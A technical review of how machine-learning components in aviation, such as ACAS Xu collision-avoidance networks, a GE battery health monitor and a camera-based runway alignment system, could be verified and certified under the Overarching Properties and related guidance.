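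ACAS Xu handles encounters with several intruders by combining the costs for each one. A copy that keeps only the best advice for each situation also loses these costs, so a network could match the table's advice in every entry and still be unable to handle such encounters.

### How well the networks copy

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks, one for each table, with the tables' advice. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of situations where the advice was to turn.

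Overall accuracy can't reveal this weakness because most situations need no action. Damour and colleagues found that 95% of the advice at distances above 10,000 feet is "clear of conflict". A program that always gave that answer would be 95% accurate at those distances but would never advise an avoidance maneuver.

Some of the disagreement may reflect differences between versions of the table rather than copying errors. The networks come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, while Boniol and colleagues appear to have used tables from the 2020 standard, so some of the networks' answers may match an older table. An applicant would need to record which version of the table a network was trained to copy, since otherwise nobody could tell copying errors from differences between versions.

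### Proving stated properties

In most formal verification of these networks, researchers have written down properties that a sensible system should have and used a solver to prove or refute them, rather than comparing the networks with the tables. Genin, Papusha and colleagues give an example in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*: the system should not alert if the intruder is distant and much slower.

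In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver built for this task, and ten properties to test it on. The solver looks for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the property's conditions but produces a forbidden output. Each unit in these networks outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Once the solver assumes one of these cases for every unit, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 units could have $2^{300}$ combinations of cases, so the solver has to rule out large groups of them at once. If it eliminates them all without finding a counterexample, it has proved the property for every input in the region, including those between the table's entries.

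Early runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The ten properties have since become a standard benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) both describe the same set of 186 problems, with four properties tested on all 45 networks, six tested on one network each, and a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Faster solvers make proofs more practical without making the list of properties more complete. Damour and colleagues object that the ten properties have no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard and don't think they are enough for certification.

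A network that violates a property for some inputs may do so only rarely. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates the second of the ten properties. Safety analysts are used to working with probabilities, but this one depends on how often each kind of encounter is assumed to occur, and that assumption needs as much scrutiny as the encounter model behind the tables.

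The ten properties also concern single decisions, whereas avoiding a collision takes a series of them. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023), Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues analyzed five of the networks together with the aircraft's motion and the logic that switches between networks. They proved that the aircraft stayed safe in every scenario they proposed, even with some uncertainty about its starting position. Two of the team, Bak and Tran, had concluded in a 2022 paper that the compressed early prototype was unsafe. Both results can be true because the 2023 proof covers only the chosen scenarios.

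### When the tables fail the properties

Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties on the tables themselves. They first converted each table into a binary decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no tests in which identical branches are stored only once. The diagram contains exactly the same advice as the table, and a computer can search it efficiently for counterexamples.

Four of the ten properties failed on at least one table. The first and second each failed on three of the five tables, and the fifth and seventh on two each. The researchers confirmed the counterexamples in the original tables, so the conversion did not cause the failures.

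Some of these failures may come from applying a property too widely. In the competition reports, the fifth and seventh properties are checked on only one network each, so they may not have been meant to hold for every previous advice. This explanation is less likely for failures of the first and second properties, because the benchmark applies them to all 45 networks.

At each counterexample, a network has to either disagree with the table or violate the property. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the property should count as the ground truth. A solver can't determine this, because the answer depends on what the stakeholders want. The table might contain a mistake, or it might be handling a case that whoever wrote the property overlooked.

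Having both a table and a list of properties makes it possible to locate different faults:

| Finding | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The network disagrees with a table entry that the stakeholders accept | The copy (Correctness) | Retrain the network or store the table's answer |
| The network and the table agree but violate a stated property | The table or the property (Intent) | Ask the stakeholders which to change |
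| The network passes every property but disagrees with the table elsewhere | The list of properties has a gap | Compare the network with the table directly |

### The Collins study of a network without a table

Engineers can't make these distinctions for a network that learned without a table. Cofer, who works for Collins Aerospace, reports on a 2023 study with Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev. They examined a Boeing network that plans an aircraft's route around an intruder. The network learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which penalized it for coming within 2,000 meters of the other aircraft and rewarded it for returning to its route. It had already flown in a controlled test with two light aircraft.

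The team used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to examine what happens when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 meters apart. The distance $d$ between them changes at the rate

$$\dot{d} = v_i \cos\alpha - v_o \cos\varphi$$

The first term is the speed at which the intruder moves away along the line between the aircraft, and the second is the speed at which the network's own aircraft moves toward the intruder. If $\dot{d}$ is negative at 2,000 meters, the aircraft are about to get too close. The network can turn its aircraft by at most 3 degrees per second, so the team considered only cases in which some permitted turn would have prevented this.

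Marabou found a violation at every intruder bearing the team sampled between 0 and 180 degrees. In Cofer's summary, the aircraft "does not turn away from incoming intruder" at the minimum distance. The team also wrote down the expected maneuver for six kinds of encounter, such as a head-on approach, and the network produced it in only one. When the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 meters apart, the network always turned away from the intruder. In another test, a small change to the input switched the output from a strong left turn to a right turn.

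The team attributes the failure at minimum distance to the simulator, which rarely produced these critical situations and so gave the network little chance to learn from them. The failure wasn't a copying error, since the network had nothing to copy, and the penalty already included the intention to stay 2,000 meters apart. Engineers wrote the six expected maneuvers only after training, so until then some of the desired behavior had not been recorded in a form anyone could test.

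For ACAS Xu, by contrast, engineers can look up the table's advice wherever a network goes wrong and use it instead.

### The safety net

A safety net stores the table's answers for the situations in which the network is wrong. Before each decision in flight, a conventional program checks whether the current situation is one of these. If it is, the aircraft uses the stored answer, and otherwise it uses the network's.

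Damour and colleagues trained a network to copy the table for a reduced version of ACAS Xu in which both aircraft fly at constant speed. They divided the remaining situations into 304,000 boxes, with table entries at the corners. For each box, they tried to prove that the network could give only advice found at one of the box's corners. A fast, approximate tool settled many of the boxes in about 15 minutes, and exact solvers took two to three days on the rest. Boxes that failed this check went into the safety net.

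This method covers every point inside a box, but it is lenient where the table's advice changes. In about 87% of the boxes, only one answer counts as correct. In the others, the advice at any corner counts as correct, so if it is "strong left" at one corner and "strong right" at another, the network may output either.

Christensen and colleagues took the opposite approach in two simplified, open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They compared the networks with the tables at every entry:

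| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The safety net holds the remaining entries. In the system for climbs and descents, it holds about 800,000 entries and accounts for nearly all of the system's size. Each combined system matches its table at every entry. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objective of testing the model against its requirements (LM-10) and replaces the statistical limit on performance in service (LM-04) with a guarantee of zero error.

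The guarantee holds only at the table's entries. In flight, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest entry. If the 41 bearings in the turning system are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. Testing the network at the entries can't show whether the advice is still acceptable after rounding, because that depends on the grid. The systems are also much simpler than the real ones. The turning system fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, while a full version of ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion entries for each part of the table.

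### An argument with recorded doubts

*Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (Späth, Varchev and colleagues, 2025) applies the Overarching Properties to three published machine-learning systems, including a collision avoidance network. According to Daw and Holloway's summary, the network imitates a validated table, and the argument combines formal verification with run-time safety nets. The validated table supports the Intent property. Verification shows where the network agrees with the table, and the safety net covers the cases where agreement has not been shown.

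The applicant has to answer each defeater (a recorded reason for doubt) or accept a weaker conclusion. Späth and colleagues want authorities to be able to compare how different applicants justify similar technology. Recorded defeaters help because an authority can ask the next applicant about the same doubt.

Damour and colleagues give a good example in an earlier argument of about 120 elements for their version of ACAS Xu. It includes the defeater that using standardized data may not be enough validation, even for a faithful copy of tables that authorities have recognized. They answer this with simulations that compare the network-based system with the original tables across many encounters. The simulations are a reasonable answer to doubts about the copy, but they can't reveal an error in the tables, because both systems would make it. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems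 using ML techniques* extends this kind of argument to the draft joint industry standard.

The research on ACAS Xu suggests several defeaters that an authority could raise today:

| Claim | Defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The table records what the stakeholders want | Some entries violate properties that experts wrote down | A decision on each counterexample |
| The record is complete | It may omit the rule between entries and the costs needed for several intruders | Written requirements for both |
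| The system follows the table | The comparison covered only the entries | Proofs over whole boxes, with stricter rules at boundaries |
| The safety net takes over when needed | The program that checks the store could be faulty | Ordinary software assurance under DO-178C |

The first two questions concern Intent and need the judgment of people who understand collision avoidance. The other two concern Correctness, and existing methods can largely answer them.

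Even with a convincing argument, the network might not gain approval soon. Christensen and colleagues say that wrong advice could be catastrophic, which would ordinarily call for DAL A. That level is above the current limits in both EASA's guidance and the draft joint standard.

An applicant might also replace the network with decision diagrams. Those that Boniol and colleagues built take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, compared with 0.5 MB for the networks alone and at least 65 MB for networks with a safety net. The diagrams reproduce the table's advice exactly and need no training. But they leave out the costs, so they can handle only one intruder at a time, and Boniol and colleagues expect adding the costs to make them much larger.

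## A battery health monitor trained on measurements

The ACAS Xu networks copy tables that already existed. Nobody has such a table for an aging battery, but engineers can measure the charge it holds. In *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023), Paul, Prince and colleagues trained two networks on such measurements and worked out how to argue that networks like these possess the Overarching Properties. The team worked at General Electric (GE), which makes aircraft engines and avionics, and the FAA paid for the study.

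### A backup battery for the flight recorder

An aircraft that loses electrical power in an emergency can also lose the recording that would explain what happened. In March 1999, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended fitting cockpit voice recorders with an independent power source that switches on automatically and keeps them running for 10 minutes, according to *Feasibility of Battery Backup for Flight Recorders*. GE designed a similar power supply for the flight data recorder. It passes aircraft power to the recorder when available and otherwise draws on a battery.

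GE added a battery health monitor containing the two networks. One network estimates the battery's state of charge, and the monitor triggers a recharge when the estimate falls to 30%. The other estimates the battery's state of health, and the monitor signals a need for maintenance when that estimate falls below 70%. The monitor is meant to save money by reducing how often the battery is cycled and replaced.

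If the monitor estimates the charge at 50% when it is really 10%, it won't trigger a recharge, and the recorder may stop during an emergency. An estimate that is too low only causes an unnecessary recharge. GE's safety analysis covered two failures of the whole supply: losing backup power, and providing it when it isn't needed. The FAA's minimum performance standard for these supplies classes both as minor, which leads to DAL D. The supply feeds only the recorder, so a failure loses data but doesn't affect the flight.

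GE chose to begin with a case in which failure would do little harm. It considered collision avoidance and camera-based perception too, but left perception until it had more experience. GE also wanted data from a trusted source, and NASA had already published measurements of lithium-ion batteries. GE therefore had its data before it wrote its requirements.

### Measurements from four batteries

State of health compares the charge a full battery holds now, $Q_{\text{full}}$, with the charge it is rated to hold when new. State of charge is the fraction of $Q_{\text{full}}$ that remains at time $t$ during a discharge, where $I$ is the current drawn:

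$$\text{health} = \frac{Q_{\text{full}}}{Q_{\text{new}}}, \qquad \text{charge}(t) = 1 - \frac{1}{Q_{\text{full}}}\int_0^t I(\tau)\,d\tau$$

For example, a battery rated at 2 ampere-hours that now holds 1.6 has a health of 80%. If it delivers 2 amperes for 12 minutes from full charge, it uses 0.4 ampere-hours and its state of charge falls to 75%.

Measuring $Q_{\text{full}}$ directly requires draining the battery, which is the kind of cycling GE wants to reduce. In a laboratory, engineers can drain a battery as often as they like and then calculate the correct label for every earlier moment. Unlike labels for the corners of a runway, these don't depend on an annotator's judgment, though someone still has to decide what counts as empty. In the data, a battery counts as empty at 2.7 volts.

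NASA's laboratory charged and discharged four small batteries repeatedly to age them quickly. Each discharge drew a steady 2 amperes until the voltage fell to a set limit, as low as 2.2 volts for one battery. The tests ended when the batteries' capacity had fallen by about 30%, from 2 ampere-hours to 1.4. Paul and colleagues treated these discharges as equivalent to discharges in service.

| | State-of-health network | State-of-charge network |
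|---|---|---|
| Readings used | Voltage and current at the battery and at the load, temperature, time within the cycle, number of cycles | The same voltages, currents and temperature, at five moments each |
| Number of inputs | 7 | 25 |
| Batteries used for training | 3 | 1 |
| Batteries held back | 1 | 3 |

Holding back whole batteries is a better test than holding back scattered readings, because readings from one battery resemble each other. But all four batteries went through the same laboratory's procedure, so the test provides little evidence about a battery that has aged in an aircraft. Paul and colleagues plot the estimates against the measured values but give no error figures, so a reader cannot tell whether the networks meet the tolerances in GE's own requirements, 1% for health and 3% for charge.

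### From the stakeholders' needs to the data

GE collected the stakeholders' needs from the FAA's standard, two industry standards for recorders and their power supplies, and a standard for environmental testing. It added a business need for lower maintenance costs, which eventually led to the neural networks. The team used these needs to write 20 system requirements and then 29 high-level software requirements for the monitor. It wrote no low-level requirements because DAL D does not require them.

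| Level | Health | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Replace the battery less often without losing backup power | Recharge it less often without losing backup power |
| System requirement | Signal when the battery needs replacing | Start a recharge when estimated charge is below 30% |
| Software requirement | Signal when health is below 70%, within 1% | Order a recharge at 30% or less, within 3% |
| Choice of method | Use a neural network | Use a neural network |
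| Data requirement | Training values from 0% to 100%, with no gap above 0.5% | The same |

The last two rows are derived requirements. The system requirements don't mention networks because GE wanted to leave the choice of method open at that level. While developing the networks, the team realized that gaps in the training data could stop the monitor from meeting the requirements above, so it added requirements for the data. It also added a conventional rule that the monitor must signal that maintenance is needed whenever the battery's voltage is below 17 volts, regardless of the network's estimate.

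These additions made the requirements more complete, but the available data did not satisfy all of them. The health measurements stop at about 70%, although they are required to go down to zero. The monitor has to recognize batteries below 70%, but the network has almost no examples of them. The state-of-charge data are much better because every discharge runs from full to nearly empty. A full discharge takes about an hour at 2 amperes, so a reading every 18 seconds would leave no gap larger than 0.5%.

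The other operating conditions show a wider mismatch:

| Quantity | Range the monitor must accept | Laboratory data |
|---|---|---|
| Battery voltage | 0 to 40 volts | About 2.2 to 4.2 volts |
| Battery current | 0 to 3 amperes | 2 amperes during discharge |
| Temperature | −15 to 55 °C | Room temperature, or "different temperatures" |
| Time since last charge | Up to 10,000 hours | About an hour |

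Paul and colleagues describe the temperatures both ways, in separate passages. The voltages differ because NASA tested single small batteries, while a recorder needs several connected in series. Software could convert between the two, but none of the 29 requirements mentions a conversion. Without one, the 17-volt rule would reject every battery in the training data.

The times and currents are harder to reconcile. A backup battery is idle most of the time. The supply can recharge it only when aircraft power is available, and then the battery isn't powering the recorder. The monitor would therefore often estimate the charge of an idle battery with a network trained on batteries under load. The number of cycles may also cause errors in the health network. In the laboratory, 100 cycles were 100 deep discharges in quick succession, while a battery in an aircraft could be old after only a few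 cycles.

### The argument for Intent

GE proposed to certify most of the power supply under existing standards and to use the Overarching Properties only for the two networks and the software that checks their inputs. GE treated the high-level requirements as the defined intended behavior. The argument for Intent has four premises, which GE labeled A1 to A4. The team worked out what evidence would be needed to support these premises for the state-of-charge network.

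Premise A1 is that the requirements correctly address all the stakeholders' constraints. The evidence would be a review similar to the one DO-178C already requires. Such a review is needed because the published requirements contain mistakes, which a careful reader can catch by comparing documents. In one version, recharging starts below 30%, while in a second version, written in a formal language for GE's database, the threshold is 35%. The requirement for the "No Fault" signal has the supply set the "RIPS Active" signal instead, which has a different meaning.

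The reviewer needs to know about batteries to judge whether the 30% threshold is right. A battery at 70% health and 30% charge holds $0.7 \times 0.3 = 21\%$ of its original capacity. Whether that can run the recorder for 10 minutes depends on the battery's size and the recorder's power demand, and none of the requirements connects the threshold to either. The reviewer would have to calculate whether the charge is enough before concluding that the requirements satisfy the original need.

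Premise A2 is that someone can verify the requirements. To check this, a reviewer would examine the plan for testing the finished component. The requirement to order a recharge at 30%, within 3%, is well suited to testing because engineers can drain the battery afterward and calculate what its charge had been. The plan would also have to specify which batteries, temperatures and loads to test.

Premise A3 is that the training data contain no malicious inputs, such as examples an attacker has altered to make the network misbehave later. GE dropped this premise for the state-of-charge network, reasoning that training data are roughly analogous to low-level requirements, whose quality developers usually need not review at DAL D. The analogy is imperfect because the data alone supply the relationship between the readings and the charge. In conventional software, a programmer would work out that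 relationship and could explain it. Leaving the data unreviewed therefore weakens the check on intent more than leaving out low-level requirements would.

Premise A4 is that the component will handle abnormal inputs properly. A reviewer would look in the requirements and design documents for a mechanism for this. GE's monitor reports a failure if the battery's voltage, current or temperature goes outside the ranges it must accept. Those ranges are much wider than the ranges in the training data, so an idle battery at 50 °C would pass the check even if the training data contained nothing like it. The requirements also limit the cycle count to 200 but don't specify what happens on cycle 201. Paul and colleagues write that the network should never make decisions on combinations of inputs outside its training data, and separate limits on each reading cannot enforce that.

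None of the four premises requires the training data to represent real operations. GE included a related premise under Correctness, that the test data must adequately represent the foreseeable operating conditions. The team concedes that this may be impossible to guarantee when conditions vary continuously, as temperature does. The rest of the evidence for Correctness would come from testing against the requirements and with abnormal inputs.

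Paul and colleagues give average squared error as an example of a measure used in training. It penalizes estimates that are 10% too high and 10% too low equally, but for this battery, only the high estimate could leave the recorder without power. GE's tolerances are also symmetrical, so neither would reflect the stakeholders' likely preference for erring on the low side.

### Two accounts of the outcome

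Daw and Holloway conclude that GE established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent and Correctness because of limits on how representative the data were. GE's own summary, in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, is more favorable. It says the team showed its approach was viable, with arguments that "sufficiently considered all safety risks". It adds that the team moved on to a runway alignment system at DAL A because the study covered only a minor failure and fairly simple operating conditions.

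The two accounts are mostly about different things, since GE was judging whether its arguments covered the right risks, while Daw and Holloway were judging whether the evidence showed that a network had the properties. An argument can cover the risk of unrepresentative data by including a premise that the data are representative, even if that premise is false. In the 2023 report, GE marked some goals in its argument as incomplete because it had produced no evidence for them, and it described its reviews and tests as potential strategies. Those arguments therefore do not show that either network has all three properties.

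The accounts also describe different networks. Daw and Holloway refer to the state-of-health network, but the argument that GE worked through in 2023 is for the state-of-charge network. The missing data below 70% affect only the state-of-health network, so it should be judged more harshly.

That gap also helps explain why Daw and Holloway found both Intent and Correctness deficient. The training data would not meet GE's requirement for health values from 0% to 100%. GE could narrow the requirement to 70% and above, which the data could meet, but the requirements would then no longer cover the worn-out batteries that the monitor is supposed to find.

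The 2023 report does not support the finding on Innocuity. Nobody can identify which parts of a network its requirements don't call for, so GE argued for Innocuity indirectly. Safety analysts would identify every way the network could fail with an unacceptable effect, and the requirements would include protection against each one. A component that met its requirements would then have no unacceptable effects. This argument depends on Correctness, so it cannot establish Innocuity while Correctness is in doubt.

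Daw and Holloway cite a report on the study's second phase and a 2024 conference paper, so GE may have changed the argument by the time those were written. For instance, GE could have shown that conventional safeguards such as the 17-volt rule keep any error by the network within the minor class. Innocuity would then depend on those safeguards and on the low stakes, and the same reasoning would be much harder to use for a DAL A function.

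GE could fill much of the gap in the data with more laboratory work. It could continue aging batteries past 70% health, test complete battery packs, and repeat the discharges at −15 °C and 55 °C. Each test would also measure the correct answers. Testing idle time would take much longer. The monitor must accept up to 10,000 hours since the last charge, so one test of that limit at normal speed would take almost 14 months.

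## Runway alignment from camera images

A camera-based system is harder to specify than the collision avoidance networks, which engineers could compare with a table, or the battery network, whose estimates they could check by measuring the charge afterward. Nobody can write down which pixels make a runway. GE's July 2026 report for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, addresses this problem using a hypothetical function whose failure could be catastrophic.

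### A hypothetical system for the landing roll

The system would keep an airplane on the middle of the runway after touchdown while it slows to a stop. GE imagines it as a backup for emergencies in which the pilots are incapacitated, as on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. The airplane has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, which contains an input filter and a neural network. The filter should block images unlike those in the training data. From each image that gets through, the network computes two numbers:

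- Lateral position, $d$: how far the airplane is from the runway's centerline.
- Heading angle, $\theta$: the angle between the airplane's long axis and the centerline.

The flight management system receives all three pairs of numbers and chooses a correction, and the autopilot steers. GE considers one version that a pilot can override and another that nobody supervises. It assumes DAL A for both to test its safety arguments severely.

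GE chose this function from four candidates by scoring them on weighted criteria. Model complexity, the existence of a working implementation and the prospect of publishing the results each had a weight of 9, while the maturity of existing verification evidence had a weight of 0. In line with these weights, the report develops its arguments in much more detail than the evidence for them.

### One simulated runway

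GE used public data and a public network. The images come from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, where a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan moves along runway 04 of Grant County International Airport. A simulated camera on the right wing took one image per second in four lighting conditions. The simulator can supply the airplane's exact position for each image, so the labels don't depend on an annotator's judgment. But the images cover only one runway, one type of airplane and one camera position.

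That camera position doesn't match GE's design. The centerline would appear in a different part of the image from a camera on the nose or left wing, so a network trained on right-wing images would probably estimate $d$ incorrectly. Two of the three subsystems would therefore need data that GE does not have.

The network's developers simplified the images before training. They cropped out the sky and the airplane's nose, converted the image to grayscale, and divided it into 128 square blocks. For each block, they kept only the average of its 16 brightest pixels, then shifted all the values so that they averaged 0.5. The network receives these 128 numbers instead of a photograph. Using only the brightest pixels assumes that they matter most, which favors bright paint on a dark surface but would equally favor any other bright object.

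The network has layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 units before its two outputs. If the first layer is just the input, the network has about 2,300 parameters. A similar taxiing network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has more than two million parameters. The developers wanted a network simple enough to analyze with Marabou, the solver the Collins team used on Boeing's avoidance network. But a solver has to be given a property to prove, and nobody knows how to express "the airplane is 2 meters left of the centerline" as a condition on 128 brightness values.

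GE studied the network trained on all four lighting conditions together and compared it with networks trained on only one:

| Lighting | Training images | Test images | Error, trained on all lighting | Error, trained on this lighting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 44,786 | 6,588 | 3.23 | 2.32 |
| Afternoon | 44,879 | 6,595 | 3.73 | 3.27 |
| Overcast | 44,544 | 6,561 | 2.73 | 1.17 |
| Night | 45,118 | 6,652 | 15.74 | 21.59 |
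| Total | 179,327 | 26,396 | | |

The combined network's error at night is about four to six times its error in the other conditions, though GE describes it as "an order worse". The networks trained on a single daytime condition did far worse at night, with errors from 69 to 103, so including night images helped. Night has slightly more training images than any other condition, so a shortage of them doesn't explain the remaining error. GE does not identify the cause.

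It is also hard to tell how serious these errors are. The figures appear to combine both outputs into one average:

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(\hat d_i - d_i)^2 + (\hat\theta_i - \theta_i)^2\right]$$

Here $\hat d_i$ and $\hat\theta_i$ are the network's estimates for image $i$. If $d$ is in meters and $\theta$ in degrees, a night error of 15.74 could mean a typical position error of about 4 meters with perfect heading estimates, a typical heading error of about 4 degrees with perfect position estimates, or something in between. An average also doesn't show how large the worst errors are.

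Training minimizes the same sum, so it treats an error of 1 meter as equal to an error of 1 degree. At 30 meters per second, an airplane pointing 1 degree off the centerline moves sideways by about half a meter every second. Whether that is as bad as being 1 meter off the centerline depends on the speed and the width of the runway. The formula weights the two errors equally in every case, and none of GE's requirements mentions this weighting.

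### The requirements and what they omit

GE wrote one requirement at each of three levels and added a fourth for the flight management system:

| Level | Requirement, in short |
|---|---|
| System | Each perception subsystem shall compute the angle between the airplane's centerline and the runway's during approach and landing |
| High-level | The network shall compute the same angle in the same phases when it receives a filtered image |
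| Low-level | The training data shall include augmentation that covers all known, non-malicious input variations that can affect the output in foreseeable operating conditions |
| Downstream | The flight management system shall announce a failure to determine lateral position when all three inputs disagree for 10 consecutive cycles |

The first two requirements are incomplete with respect to Intent because they include the heading angle but not the lateral position. An airplane rolling parallel to the centerline but 10 meters to one side has a heading angle of zero. A network that reported only this angle would satisfy both requirements, but the flight management system would get no signal to steer back toward the centerline.

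A traceability check would not reveal the omission. The high-level requirement traces to the system requirement because it repeats most of its wording, and it leaves out the same thing. To find the omission, a reviewer would have to compare the requirements with the system description, which lists both outputs, or with what the autopilot needs.

The requirements also set no limit on error, so a network could be wrong by 20 degrees and still meet the requirement to compute an angle. Boeing gave researchers a usable limit for TaxiNet, a very similar network that also estimates position and heading from a camera on the right wing. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the airplane always stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. Engineers could use a limit like this to work out how accurate the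 network has to be at different speeds, and then decide whether the night error is acceptable. GE's requirements give them no way to do this.

The requirements also name the wrong operating phase, approach. GE's hazard assessment defines approach as the part of the flight before the landing flare, when the airplane is still in the air. But the system is supposed to work after touchdown, and its images show an airplane on the runway. The requirements therefore specify a function that the stakeholders did not request and the data do not support.

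GE derived the low-level requirement from its hazard assessment. The airplane could leave the runway if the system steers incorrectly, which could happen if the perception subsystems output misleading numbers. A network could output such numbers if its training data lacked common disturbances, such as noise or a tilted image, so GE required the data to include them. This is a practical way to write requirements for a network whose parts engineers cannot trace to its purpose. But it describes how the network might fail and leaves the desired behavior to the higher-level requirements, much as the four prohibitions on the thrust reverser never required it to deploy.

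The phrase "all known" makes the low-level requirement difficult to check. A reviewer needs a list of the known variations, and a team that knows of fewer variations can meet the requirement more easily. The requirement also covers only what goes into the training data. Night is a known variation and appears in a quarter of the training images, yet the network still performs much worse at night.

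GE calls the low-level requirement notional, leaves analysis of the requirement's quality out of scope, and says its list of failure conditions is only representative. The defects therefore don't undermine the form of GE's arguments, but those arguments could not establish Intent for this system with these requirements.

### The revised arguments

The arguments apply to any component that consists of an input filter and a network trained by supervised learning. As in the battery study by Paul and colleagues, the written requirements are the component's defined intended behavior.

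For Intent, the requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable, and nobody may use the network outside the scope the stakeholders want. GE adds that the development data must suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect examples. Following the FAA's roadmap, GE reasons that the algorithm a network learns from its data replaces low-level requirements.

This corrects a weakness in the battery argument, where no premise under Intent required the training data to represent real operations. In the runway argument, training images of only one runway would count against Intent if the stakeholders wanted the system to work at other airports. The written requirements remain the official record of intended behavior, but a reviewer must also examine the data.

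The premises for Correctness cover the training process, the data for the final tests, and the checks on both the trained network and the version installed on the aircraft. Engineers can use these premises to connect measurable properties of the network, such as accuracy and stability, to the safety assessment. This works only if the requirements set limits that engineers can compare with the measurements.

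Like EASA, GE wants engineers to keep the development data separate from the final test data. But the 26,396 test images come from the same simulated runway as the training images, so even strict separation would provide no evidence about performance on a second runway.

For Innocuity, GE keeps the approach of the battery study, in which analysts identify every failure condition and write requirements to mitigate each one. GE now deliberately defines a failure condition broadly, as any behavior of the component that can contribute to an unacceptable impact. Any network will sometimes give a wrong answer to an ordinary image it has not seen before. GE considers this acceptable behavior because nobody expects a network to be right every time, but counts a wrong answer as a failure condition if it could endanger the aircraft.

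The conclusion depends on the analysts having found every failure condition, which GE concedes is hard to prove mathematically for a system operating in the real world.

### Relying on downstream systems

In the battery study, all the requirements that protected against failures applied to the component itself. GE now also allows requirements on the systems that receive the component's outputs, because a perception subsystem cannot detect some of its own errors. For example, if the right-wing network places the airplane on the centerline when it is 5 meters away, the subsystem has only the image and the network's training to rely on, and those produced the error. The flight management system can compare the network's estimate with two others.

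The change also shifts work to other engineers, who verify that the flight management system meets the downstream requirements, using the existing standards for conventional software. To show Innocuity, the applicant needs to show only that those requirements exist and are adequate. This fits the FAA's preference for existing methods and makes Innocuity depend less on the network being correct.

In GE's example, the flight management system announces a failure only when all three inputs disagree, but networks trained on similar images may make the same error. If all three position estimates are off by a similar amount at night, they will agree and the system will give no warning. The requirement also doesn't specify how large a difference counts as disagreement or how long a cycle lasts. At one image per second, the rate in the training data, 10 cycles would take 10 seconds, during which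 an airplane moving at 30 meters per second would travel 300 meters. In the version without a pilot, an announcement alone would not keep the airplane on the runway.

GE describes redundancy as a simple, notional choice and says others are possible. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) outlines a landing system with more varied checks. A network only locates the runway's corners in the image, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from them. Other software checks the network's confidence and whether the corners form a plausible runway, then compares the position with estimates from radio and satellite navigation. Radio and satellite navigation are unlikely to fail for the same reason as a camera, so their agreement with the camera-based position is better evidence than agreement among three similar networks.

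GE also relies on upstream systems. The argument for the component assumes that images are processed in exactly the same way in training, in the final tests and in flight, and that engineers verify this processing separately. Otherwise, a property established in testing might not hold on the aircraft. The assumption matters a great deal for this network because the processing discards nearly all of the original image.

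### What GE leaves open

Two of the unanswered questions GE lists directly concern the record of intended behavior. One is how to test efficiently whether a data set represents complex operating conditions, and the other is how to define an off-nominal input so that engineers can design the filter. GE also asks how to detect a network's failures in flight, whether the arguments could include some explanation of how the network works, and how to estimate the probability that it will fail. At DAL A, testing alone could not plausibly provide that estimate.

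The Intent argument depends on the filter, which should keep the network within its intended scope. A battery monitor can at least reject a voltage outside a stated range, but an image has no such obvious limit, because each of the 128 numbers can be ordinary even when the whole picture shows something the network was not trained on.

It is also unclear how strict the filter should be. The network may produce misleading numbers from an unfamiliar image if the filter is too lenient, and the flight management system may receive no numbers if it is too strict. GE's hazard assessment classes both outcomes as catastrophic when they affect all three subsystems, so rejecting every doubtful image would not be a safe default.

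### One system under both frameworks

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) shows how these difficulties look under both EASA's concept paper and the Overarching Properties. It applies the two frameworks to ADIMA, a system without a camera that detects which devices are connected to an aircraft's shared computer. ADIMA measures how voltage varies with current in a device and compares the curve with those of red, green, blue and yellow LEDs. It can then assign suitable lighting tasks to the LEDs. Cabin lighting falls under DAL D and emergency lighting under DAL A.

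ADIMA has two networks. A classifier identifies an LED's color, and an autoencoder detects unfamiliar devices by compressing each measured curve and trying to reconstruct it. If the reconstruction is poor, the curve is probably unlike those in the training data. The original data set contained 1,600 curves, from 20 measurements of each of 20 LEDs in each color.

The autoencoder does the job that GE assigns to its input filter. The classifier made no errors on the training and validation data, but in tests it also gave LED colors to motors and empty sockets, usually with almost complete confidence. The autoencoder caught these inputs. However, it missed a different type of green LED in the temperature test data because that LED's curve was normal for a blue LED.

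The team had been examining the effects of cable length and temperature, but a different model of LED caused the unexpected result. Someone had to know that green LEDs can have different curves and either include the other type in the training data or exclude it from the permitted parts. A stricter limit on unfamiliar inputs would not have helped.

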